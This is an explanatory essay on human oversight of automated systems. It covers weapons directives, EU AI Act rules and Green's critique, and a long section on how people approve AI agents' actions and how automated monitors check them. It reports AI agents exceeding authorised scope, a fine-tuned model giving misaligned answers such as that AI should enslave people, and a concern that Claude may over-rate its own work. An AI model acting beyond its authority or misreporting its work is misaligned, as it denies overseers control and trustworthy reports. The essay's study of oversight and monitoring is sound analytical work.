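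Behaviour learned in one task can also carry over to others in ways that nobody wanted. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that were not disclosed to the user. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, including that AI should enslave people. It did so about 20 percent of the time on a selected set of questions. AI agents have also gone beyond what people authorised them to do.

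Betley and colleagues then changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code stayed the same, but the model largely stopped giving harmful answers to other questions. The reason for a decision can therefore affect what a model learns from it, even if the decision does not change. A drone company that trains software only on its operator's landings, without her reasons, can't be sure which lesson the software will apply above an unfamiliar park.

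The company can hold back whole types of landing from training and test the software on them, as Binz and colleagues did with logical reasoning. This is much better than testing only on familiar sites, but the testers still have to think of the types. If the software meets a case that none of them imagined, a designer can't say that she meant a rule to cover it, but she can still be asked why she let the drone decide in that case without calling anyone.

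## Legal requirements for human judgement

A drone company can decide for itself when its software should call someone, but a company that builds autonomous weapons for the US military must follow an official policy that requires a role for human judgement. The European Union will soon require human oversight of software that screens job applicants. Both sets of rules leave most design choices open.

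### The American weapons directive

The best-known requirement is in the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons. *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps the phrase. Its glossary defines "failure", "fielding" and "target selection", but not "appropriate levels" or "human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity.

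The directive defines types of weapon more exactly. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected, while an autonomous one can select its own. If an operator selects a particular formation of enemy tanks, the weapon is semi-autonomous, even if it tracks the tanks and times its own shots. If the operator tells it to attack any tank of a certain model, it is autonomous, because a model of tank doesn't count as a specific group.

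Autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before they enter service. The officials check that the design allows appropriate levels of human judgement. Before a weapon enters service, they also check that trained operators can readily understand the controls, see the system's status and switch its functions on and off. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, as are some supervised autonomous systems, such as those that defend ships and bases against incoming missiles.

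In practice, "appropriate" means whatever the responsible officials accept for a particular weapon. This flexibility is reasonable because a ship's crew may have seconds to stop a missile, while the planners of an air strike may have days. But a reader of the directive can't tell which designs would fail this standard.

According to Breaking Defense, the 2023 revision grew from 15 pages to 24 without imposing major new limits. DoD ManTech, a Pentagon website, quotes an official who called it "a clarification, not a major change". The two versions differ on what can be waived for urgent military need. Firlej and Taeihagh found that under the 2012 version, officials could waive both testing and a person's ability to step in, which left the legal review as the only firm requirement. The 2023 waiver covers the senior review. When that review is waived, senior officials don't have to check that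 the design allows human judgement, but the general duty to allow it remains.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update within 90 days, followed by yearly reviews. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) dates the memorandum to 5 June, so the update was due by 3 September. A newer text may therefore have replaced the 2023 wording. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee has endorsed a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, along with "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force.

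The phrase is loose enough to fit very different arrangements. In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets, according to a Bloomberg article carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current systems as ones in which a human initiates actions, and future ones as "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In the second arrangement, the person would have at most a veto. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Either arrangement could satisfy the directive if senior officials considered it appropriate.

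Anthropic, whose AI the Pentagon uses on classified networks, wanted a stricter rule under which people would make the final decision to use force. It fell out with the Pentagon after insisting on this.

### The American argument at the UN

The United States avoids the word "control", which it considers misleading and too restrictive because it can suggest that a weapon must depend on constant human input. Its delegation to the UN talks also argued that pressing a button by reflex involves little judgement, and that automation can implement judgement.

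The point about the button agrees with the evidence that people often accept a machine's bad advice. The point about automation is also right in some cases. Suppose a commander decides to destroy a bridge at night, when it is empty. A guided bomb is more likely than an unguided one to carry out her decision. But she has considered that particular bridge. If a weapon chooses among targets she has never seen, it relies on a judgement she made about a class of targets, and she may not have thought of the exceptions.

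The first point also doesn't support the second. If an operator approves strikes by reflex, her job is badly designed, and removing her is only one possible remedy. The military could also give her fewer recommendations, more time, and a source of information other than the weapon.

The argument also raises a problem for the directive. A weapon that recommends individual targets and waits for the operator to select one by pressing a button counts as semi-autonomous and is exempt from the senior review, though the general duty still applies. Yet by the delegation's own account, a person in this arrangement may exercise almost no judgement.

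### Weapons policy and car policy

A law can require direct control (a person can step in), indirect control (people have reason to trust the design), or both. Firlej and Taeihagh found that American weapons policy requires both, while policy on autonomous cars is increasingly dropping the requirement for direct control.

In 2018, federal guidance on automated vehicles stated that regulations would "no longer assume" a human driver. State rules varied when Firlej and Taeihagh wrote in 2020. Illinois and Connecticut required a licensed driver in the seat, ready to take over. California allowed cars without anyone inside if remote operators monitored them and could step in. Florida, Arizona and several other states did not require a driver at all.

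States that did not require a driver relied on requirements for the car, which might include reaching a safe state after a malfunction or recording its speed and position before a crash. No state in the comparison required cars to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment". Firlej and Taeihagh conclude that regulators saw the driver mainly as a temporary safety backup. They consider California's approach, which combines a trusted design with a person as last resort, the closest to weapons policy.

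They contrast public fear of autonomous weapons with hope for autonomous cars, but the difference in policy also has a better justification. Regulators can count crashes per mile and compare software with human drivers. An attacker has to weigh expected harm to civilians against military advantage, and no similar count shows afterwards whether she weighed them correctly. Good test results can therefore justify replacing a driver more easily than replacing a commander. However, a car's software may also have to determine whom to endanger in an unavoidable crash, and the federal guidance did not specify any ethical principles for that choice.

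Both direct and indirect control had gaps. The weapons directive required that a person be able to intervene, but gave no specific guidance on when to do so. For indirect control, Firlej and Taeihagh point out that nobody can exhaustively test software that keeps learning in use. For cars, there was no minimum vision test to establish that the software could recognise pedestrians and traffic signs.

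### Meaningful human control

Many campaigners want a requirement of "meaningful human control", which sounds stronger than appropriate judgement. Just Security lists "meaningful human control", "effective human control" and "appropriate human judgment" as rival terms for human agency over weapons. The philosophers of technology Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the first term more exactly in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), drawing on philosophical work about when people are responsible for their actions.

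"Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems: A Philosophical Account" sets two necessary conditions for such control. Under the tracking condition, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its environment. Under the tracing condition, its actions must be traceable to at least one person involved in its design or use who understands what the system can do and that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

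Suppose a commander sends a drone to circle an area for two hours and attack any air-defence radar it detects. The drone recognises radars only by their signals. After an hour, the enemy parks a mobile radar beside a hospital. The commander would call off the attack if she knew, but the drone attacks the radar.

The drone fails the tracking condition because it cannot respond to the most important reason against attacking. Whether it meets the tracing condition depends on what people knew. Perhaps the commander believed after a short briefing that the drone avoids hospitals, while an engineer knew that it doesn't but didn't know that anyone would fly it over a town. Each has half of the necessary understanding, so the attack can't be traced to either in the required sense.

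Changes to the drone or the people affect the two conditions differently:

| Version | Tracking | Tracing |
|---|---|---|
| The commander misunderstands the drone | Fails | Fails |
| The commander understands its limits and her responsibility | Fails | Met |
| She understands them, and the drone breaks off near any hospital on its map | Met for hospitals on the map | Met |
| She misunderstands the drone, but an operator who sees only the radar signal has five seconds to approve | Fails | Fails |

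The last version fails both conditions even though it has a human in the loop, while the third comes closest to meeting them with nobody approving the attack. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account therefore supports part of the American argument, because a system can be designed to act on human reasons, and having someone press a button doesn't guarantee that anyone's reasons affect the outcome. Their account also requires a person who understands the system well enough to answer for it, which the American argument does not.

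Their conditions are harder to use as a legal test. No system responds to every reason that might matter. For example, its map won't show a field hospital that opened on the morning of an attack. A regulator would have to decide which reasons are essential, and whose reasons count if the designer and the commander disagree. The conditions work better as questions for the people who review a weapon than as a pass-or-fail threshold.

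### The UN talks in 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover arms such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements of a possible set of rules but did not decide whether the rules would be legally binding, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

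The United States and Russia had first got several safeguards removed from the draft, according to a Washington Post report that UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI* summarises. One would have required a human to verify AI-selected targets before a strike. Others would have required systems to operate "predictably" and "reliably".

In Firlej and Taeihagh's terms, the draft lost a form of direct control and part of the basis for indirect control. The second change is hard to reconcile with the American argument, because a government that trusts design to implement judgement has good reason to require reliability. But the American directive requires rigorous testing, and the objection may have been to international wording rather than to reliability itself.

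The treaty's review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a two-year mandate to work on an instrument. Most countries wanted binding rules, but the United States and Russia opposed them, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, cited in Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". The experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be a binding protocol, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

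This falls well short of the binding treaty that UN Secretary-General António Guterres had sought by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states in a General Assembly committee had called for negotiations the month before. The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and restrictions on the rest.

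Existing law still requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. Countries have not yet agreed to a dedicated protocol on how much of this work a person must do.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's 2024 AI Act covers a wide range of civilian systems but excludes military ones. Article 14 applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and border control. Providers must design these systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The measures required depend on the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

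If an employer uses software to rank job applicants, for example, the recruiter who oversees it must be in a position to:

- understand what the software can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware that people tend to rely on such software too much
- interpret its rankings correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard or reverse a ranking
- intervene, or stop it safely

The provider has to make this possible through the system's design or measures that the employer can carry out. Article 26 requires the employer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. This is more specific than "appropriate levels of human judgment", and it means that a recruiter without the authority to reverse a ranking doesn't qualify as an overseer.

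The law's second item names automation bias, which is unusual in legislation, but awareness of the bias is a weak remedy. A recruiter who knows she tends to agree with the software still needs access to the applications, time to read them and some basis for disagreeing. Article 14 does not specify how many of the software's mistakes she should be able to catch, or how a provider would measure this.

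A stricter provision covers systems that identify people from biometric data such as a face. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Separate confirmation matters because two people who each wrongly confirm 20 percent of false matches will both confirm only 4 percent if their mistakes are independent, but 20 percent if the second always follows the first. The law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate, although a false match could do serious harm in all of these areas.

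None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as *The National Law Review* reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

### Green's objection

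Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict fully automated decisions, others emphasise that officials may depart from an algorithm's advice, and others require officials' involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that all of them assume people can reliably oversee an algorithm's decisions, and that the evidence contradicts this assumption.

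He also objects that these policies can make matters worse. A government agency that would struggle to defend a faulty algorithm can adopt it more easily by promising that a person will check the results. If that person can't correct them, the promise gives the public a false sense of security and lets the agency and its supplier avoid responsibility for the harm.

The US Department of Homeland Security prohibits its staff from relying solely on AI outputs for arrests, searches or denials of government benefits, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*. Because the policy bars only sole reliance, an officer could arguably comply by glancing at a recommendation before signing it. In 2026, the department gave its chief AI officer the power to waive any requirement of the policy, including its prohibitions, if other law permits.

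Suppose a caseworker has eight hours to decide on 60 benefit claims that software has flagged as possible fraud. She has eight minutes for each, but a proper check takes an hour. If she properly checks eight claims, the decisions on the other 52 depend almost entirely on the software. All 60 decisions would still satisfy a law that requires a human decision in every case.

Green's evidence shifts the burden of proof to the agency, because the agency claims that the caseworker's review protects people. The evidence doesn't show that human oversight always fails. People may catch errors when they have independent information and are good at the task, and the caseworker might do well on the eight claims she can check.

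### What naming a person achieves

Supporters of human oversight can accept much of this and still want a named person to be responsible. Someone who wrongly loses her benefits needs an official who must explain the decision and can reverse it. Without one, the agency may blame the supplier while the supplier blames the agency's data. Armed forces already assign responsibility this way. The Pentagon's new targeting doctrine holds commanders responsible for the priorities, effects and timing of operations in their area, whatever automated tools they use.

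The reply is sound if the named person could have changed the outcome. The caseworker can reasonably answer for the eight claims she checked. Blaming her for the other 52 would punish her for not doing another 52 hours of work that day, and it would protect the manager who set the quota and the official who bought the software. They are better placed to answer for those claims because they could have changed the workload or refused the software.

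Green's proposal would shift responsibility toward the agencies that adopt algorithms. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval. The senior review in Directive 3000.09 similarly makes officials take responsibility for a weapon before anyone uses it, but it does not give the public a say.

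Even when an official has approved a system in advance, someone still has to be able to deal with individual cases. The official who approved an agency's fraud-detection software may have left by the time it wrongly flags a claim, and the claimant still needs a person with the time and authority to reopen her case. A law could require the agency to name both the official who approves the software and the person who can reopen cases.

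## Human approval and delegation in AI agents

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as searching the web, editing files or running commands. After each action, the model receives the result and chooses the next one, until it finishes the task or stops for help. The person overseeing the agent is usually its user, who may have only seconds to decide whether it should go ahead with an action.

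Suppose an engineer at the drone company asks an agent to free up space on the server that stores flight records. The agent lists the files, plans to delete every record more than a year old, writes a command to do this and runs it. Some of the old records concern an accident that investigators are still examining. The engineer can step in at five points:

| Point | How she could save the records | Why she might not |
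|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Tell the agent to keep accident records | Nothing has reminded her of them yet |
| Plan approval | Reject the plan to delete everything more than a year old | The plan doesn't mention the accident, and the agent may not follow it exactly |
| Permission prompt | Refuse the delete command | The command shows only a folder and a date |
| Interruption | Stop the agent while it is working | Some files have already gone |
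| Final review | Restore the files from a backup | There may not be a backup |

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) shows how people divided work with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session, the user gave about four instructions. Claude responded to each with around ten actions and 2,400 words of output, which would take about ten minutes to read. On average, people made 70 percent of the decisions about what to do and 20 percent of the decisions about how to do it.

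A language model attributed the decisions in the transcripts, so these percentages depend on what it classified as a decision. They also exclude sessions that ran without a person, which are a substantial share of the total.

### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define five levels of autonomy by the role of the user. They illustrate the levels with a request for help in understanding how generative AI has affected the American economy:

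| Level and user's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | Suggests search terms and summarises reports on request | Plans and leads the work |
| 2. Collaborator | Drafts a plan and does its share of the work | Edits the plan, divides up the tasks and can take over any of them |
| 3. Consultant | Leads the work, and asks for expertise and preferences | Requests changes, but may not be able to take over |
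| 4. Approver | Does the work, and asks only when it needs a password, for example, or consent to an important action | Approves, refuses or supplies what is missing |
| 5. Observer | Does everything | Reads the activity logs and can switch the agent off |

They argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, while a simple program that runs calculations all day without supervision has a lot. This usefully corrects scales that tie the two together. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, describes one such scale from 2023, in which Morris and colleagues suggest that higher levels of autonomy come with progress in capability.

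*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the five roles to the ten-level scale, and they repeat some of its faults. A level number is still ambiguous unless the scale is named. On Morris and colleagues' scale, the AI is a consultant at level 2 and a collaborator at level 3, while on Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is a collaborator at level 2 and a consultant at level 3.

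A single level still combines several design choices. In its manual mode, Claude Code asks before it runs a command, as a level 1 agent would. But it can draw up the plan by itself, as at level 3, and its user can interrupt at any time. To describe it properly, a designer has to go through each point where the user can step in.

The levels also don't measure how much an approval reduces risk, as Feng and colleagues point out. Suppose one agent can earn money alone and another needs its user's approval to do so. The first has a higher level, but the risks are similar if the user approves with one click. Feng and colleagues leave open the question of how to keep approvers from "meaningless rubber stamping".

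Their proposed test for assigning levels is less convincing. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, and testers then add increasing human help until it succeeds often enough. An agent that succeeds alone is at level 5, but one that fails alone gets a lower level even if its designers let it act without asking anyone, so the test partly measures capability after all. The result also depends on the pass mark. An agent that completes 90 percent of each task alone is at level 5 if the pass mark is 85 percent, but not if it is 95 percent. Feng and colleagues want independent bodies to certify the highest level at which an agent will operate. Under this test, an incompetent agent could be certified at a low level that falsely reassures people.

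*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent's impact and oversight from its code, which avoids the cost and danger of running the agent. An inspector could use this method to confirm that the agent has an approval step, but not that anyone reads what they approve.

### What users approve

According to The Decoder's report on data that Anthropic published in February 2026, new users of Claude Code let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. Users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of work steps compared with 5 percent for new users.

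In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. It adds that some users may just be changing a default setting that never suited them. The experienced users may also have been different from the start, because people who disliked delegating work could have given up before their 750th session. Many interruptions may be about matters of taste, so the higher rate doesn't show that experienced users catch more dangerous actions.

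Anthropic staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less partly because there was less to correct.

Users approve nearly all the permission prompts they get. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the rate at 93 percent and attributed it to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put it at 97 percent. If 97 percent of commands are safe, a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97 percent, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness.

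Anthropic therefore ran an experiment. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company for what they knew only as a coding study. During each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The researchers also ran the same commands past an automated check, a model that blocks actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The published totals imply these results:

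| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and the automated check caught 89 percent. Together they would have caught 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. The testers caught just 5 percent of the commands that the check missed, which is a discouraging result for using human approval as a backup to automated checks.

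The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an engineer whose flight records are at stake, and perhaps knew less about which files mattered. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often the check blocks safe ones. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, since users who don't have to approve every action can leave its agents running for longer. But the gap is very large, which makes it harder to explain by these objections.

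Evidence from real use also suggests that the automated check is safer than manual approval, but this evidence is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained seriously harmful actions that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. People chose their own settings, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

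In August 2026, Anthropic made the automated check the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its subscription plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its other Claude apps. For most actions, this replaces judgement in operation with judgement by design. If the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user, who then has to start reviewing commands, possibly after hours of not looking at any. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

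Users rejected 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3 percent of permission requests. They probably rejected many plans because they wanted something else, not because they saw a danger. This is a good reason to involve people at the planning stage, since users know what they want better than the agent does, though they may know less than an automated check about what a command will do.

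A company could still advertise that a person approves every action, even if that person catches only one dangerous action in seven. Wilson and colleagues would call this humanwashing, and they point to a legal incentive for it. Some rights under the EU's data protection law apply only to decisions based "solely on automated processing", so a company may escape the corresponding duties by adding a person to the process, even if that person changes no decisions.

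### Nine seconds for each decision

Even an attentive person can run out of time to check agents' decisions. Suppose one person supervises 20 agents, and each sends her a decision to approve every three minutes. She has an average of nine seconds for each decision. If she needs 45 seconds to understand one, she can properly check only one in five. To check them all, she would have to supervise no more than four agents, and even then she would fall behind whenever several decisions arrived at once.

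An automated filter could help by sending the reviewer only one in ten of the 3,200 decisions that the 20 agents raise over an eight-hour day. She would then have 90 seconds for each, but she could miss dangerous decisions that the filter didn't send her. If three of the day's decisions are dangerous and the filter passes on only two, she never sees the third, however careful she is.

Large companies already run far more agents than people could supervise in this way. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. They made more than a billion decisions that month, or over 370 a second. An automated monitor checked each action before the agent took it and blocked about one in 47,000.

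Another system reviewed the agents' work afterwards. Each week it flagged around 100,000 transcripts for more automated review, and people received about 50 of the most serious cases. The system flagged one or two transcripts in every 1,000, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. People therefore saw roughly one in every one to two million.

This is deferral on a huge scale, and it may well be the only practical way to use people's time. But the 50 cases can't show how many problems the monitors missed, because people saw only what the monitors had ranked highest. To estimate that number, reviewers would also have to read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts.

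### Does overseeing agents make people worse at it?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that lack of time is only part of the problem with human oversight. They think that using agents also weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Bainbridge similarly warned that operators lose the skills they need to take over.

They argue that people have to oversee agents as they run, because nobody can test every possible series of actions beforehand and checking the final output misses some errors. The user must do this while pursuing her own goal, and the agent produces plans, reasoning and commands faster than she can read them, so she begins to approve by habit. Because the agent does the work, she also gets less practice and becomes less able to tell good work from bad.

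They add that her approvals may then affect later models. If a developer counts approvals as success and trains on them, training will favour whatever a tired user accepts, such as confident summaries that are easy to skim. This worry is reasonable because preference training already copies raters' mistakes.

The evidence for these steps varies a great deal. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about habit, since testers blocked about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Because this decline happened within a single session, a tired tester might recover after a break, but a break would not help a developer who has forgotten how to read code.

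Mitchell and colleagues cite an observational study as evidence of lasting skill loss. It suggests that doctors who perform colonoscopies may lose skill after working with AI. Other changes at the clinics could explain this result, and the doctors were not supervising agents. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who use a language model to write essays. That evidence comes from brain activity during the task, so it doesn't show that the writers would later be worse at judging an essay.

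More directly relevant research by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, cited by Mitchell and colleagues, found that experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts explain how someone could approve a sensible plan and miss a bad action, but the findings don't show that the developers used to be more careful.

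Other evidence comes from users' own accounts. One developer, for example, calls approving an agent's steps "stultifying". Such accounts show that some people find the job tedious, but they don't measure how many errors people miss. The idea that feedback from tired users affects later models is an inference, and Mitchell and colleagues call this effect "potential".

There is good evidence that people approve dangerous actions and get worse at catching them during a long session. Months of overseeing agents could plausibly make people permanently worse at overseeing them, but this is unproven. Researchers could test this by giving developers code with planted errors to review without AI, then repeating the test after six months in which only some of them used agents.

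### Remedies and objections

Mitchell and colleagues propose changes to both the software and the organisation that uses it. Some of these changes would make users think before they approve. Before displaying its own plan, an agent could ask the engineer which flight records she wants to keep, so that the plan doesn't shape her answer. It could also show related actions together, so that she can see that 300 separate deletions would remove an entire summer's records.

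Another proposal is for employers to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the human overseer catches them, as airports do with baggage screeners. If she misses too many, she could take a break, change tasks or get more training. This is the most useful of the proposals because it directly measures how well she catches errors, but it requires many planted errors. If she catches 3 out of 20, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 38 percent. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that employers could use such monitoring as workplace surveillance.

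They recommend regular practice without AI to preserve skill, and breaks and rotation to limit fatigue. They would also separate the overseer from anyone who benefits when the agent's work is approved, and remove productivity targets that reward quick approval. Anthropic's study of coding sessions gives some reason to preserve expertise. Sessions with users who seemed to be novices ended in verified success 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for users of intermediate skill or above. But a model judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, so the two ratings are not independent.

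Nobody appears to have tested these remedies together on agents, and several take time. An overseer with nine seconds per decision can't write down her own view first. To give her more time, an employer would have to run fewer agents or ask her about fewer actions, and would lose some of the speed that made agents attractive.

One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that people evaluate the results a search engine returns, but have to authorise an agent's actions in the middle of a long plan. They also say that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. Rapid improvement will make adaptation harder, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt. Experienced users already approve less and interrupt more, though nobody has shown that this makes them better overseers.

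Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree that these help, but point out that explanations can be wrong, that users rarely read them closely, and that no interface makes up for an exhausting shift. This is their best reply, because even a clearer explanation takes time to read.

They also reject the idea that oversight will become unnecessary as developers align agents with what people want. They say this idea relies on progress nobody has yet demonstrated, and that training on the preferences of inattentive users could make matters worse.

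A harder challenge to human approval is that a machine may be the better overseer. In Anthropic's experiment, a separate automated check beat people by a wide margin, and this result didn't depend on the agent itself being well aligned. Mitchell and colleagues accept automated checks for properties that don't require judgement. But this check also blocked commands that people were supposed to judge, so the line between what is automated and what is left to people may have to move. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested the check with synthetic attacks and Anthropic strengthened it, it still missed 7 percent of them.

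### How much companies delegate

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its Claude models perform. The index uses a scale, by the research organisation Epoch AI, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

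Campbell (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude led 26 percent of this work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at the "collaborates" level or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured was fully autonomous. People were therefore still closely directing nearly three quarters of the work or doing it themselves.

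Anthropic based the index on internal records such as Slack messages, and used its own models to rate them. If Claude rates its own contribution too generously, the 26 percent is too high. The rise since February is more reliable, but only if the same model applied the same standard in both months. Anthropic acknowledges that having AI evaluate AI's work is risky and that there is no standard method.

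Surveying staff isn't clearly better. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reviewed an Anthropic risk report that drew on a survey of how employees used the company's models. It concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions. Having outsiders rate a random sample of the same records by hand would be a better check. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to its employees', which would make this possible (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*).

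Even a perfectly accurate rating would not show how well the person supervised. A task counts as AL4 whether the supervisor reads every line or only glances at the result. Supervisors are under pressure to glance because human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

OpenAI published a different measure the same month. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks by OpenAI's agents still needed human intervention. This figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 26 percent because it covers only successful tasks of that length, but it shows more directly what people contribute. Many of these tasks might have failed without them. The figure doesn't show whether the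 agents asked for help or a person had to notice the problem, which a company needs to know before deciding how closely to supervise its agents.

### When an agent exceeds its authority

In 2026, AI agents from more than one developer exceeded the scope people had authorised. That September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

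Training a model to respect limits is a way of exercising human judgement at the design stage, and OpenAI evidently thought this model's training wasn't reliable enough for a public release. One unreleased model isn't enough evidence that such training will always fail, and the decision not to release it isn't evidence that approval prompts would have worked better. There is reason to doubt that they would have, since the testers approved 910 of 1,053 dangerous commands.

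Designers can also set limits that don't depend on what a model has learned. The drone company could give its agent an account that can read accident records but can't delete them. The agent might still misunderstand the engineer's request, and she might still approve its command without looking, but the records would survive. Such a limit protects only the files someone thought to protect, so the company also needs tests that put the agent in unfamiliar situations, and someone with the authority to withdraw it if it fails them. People at OpenAI used that authority before the model's release, when they could consider a set of test results without an agent waiting for their answer.
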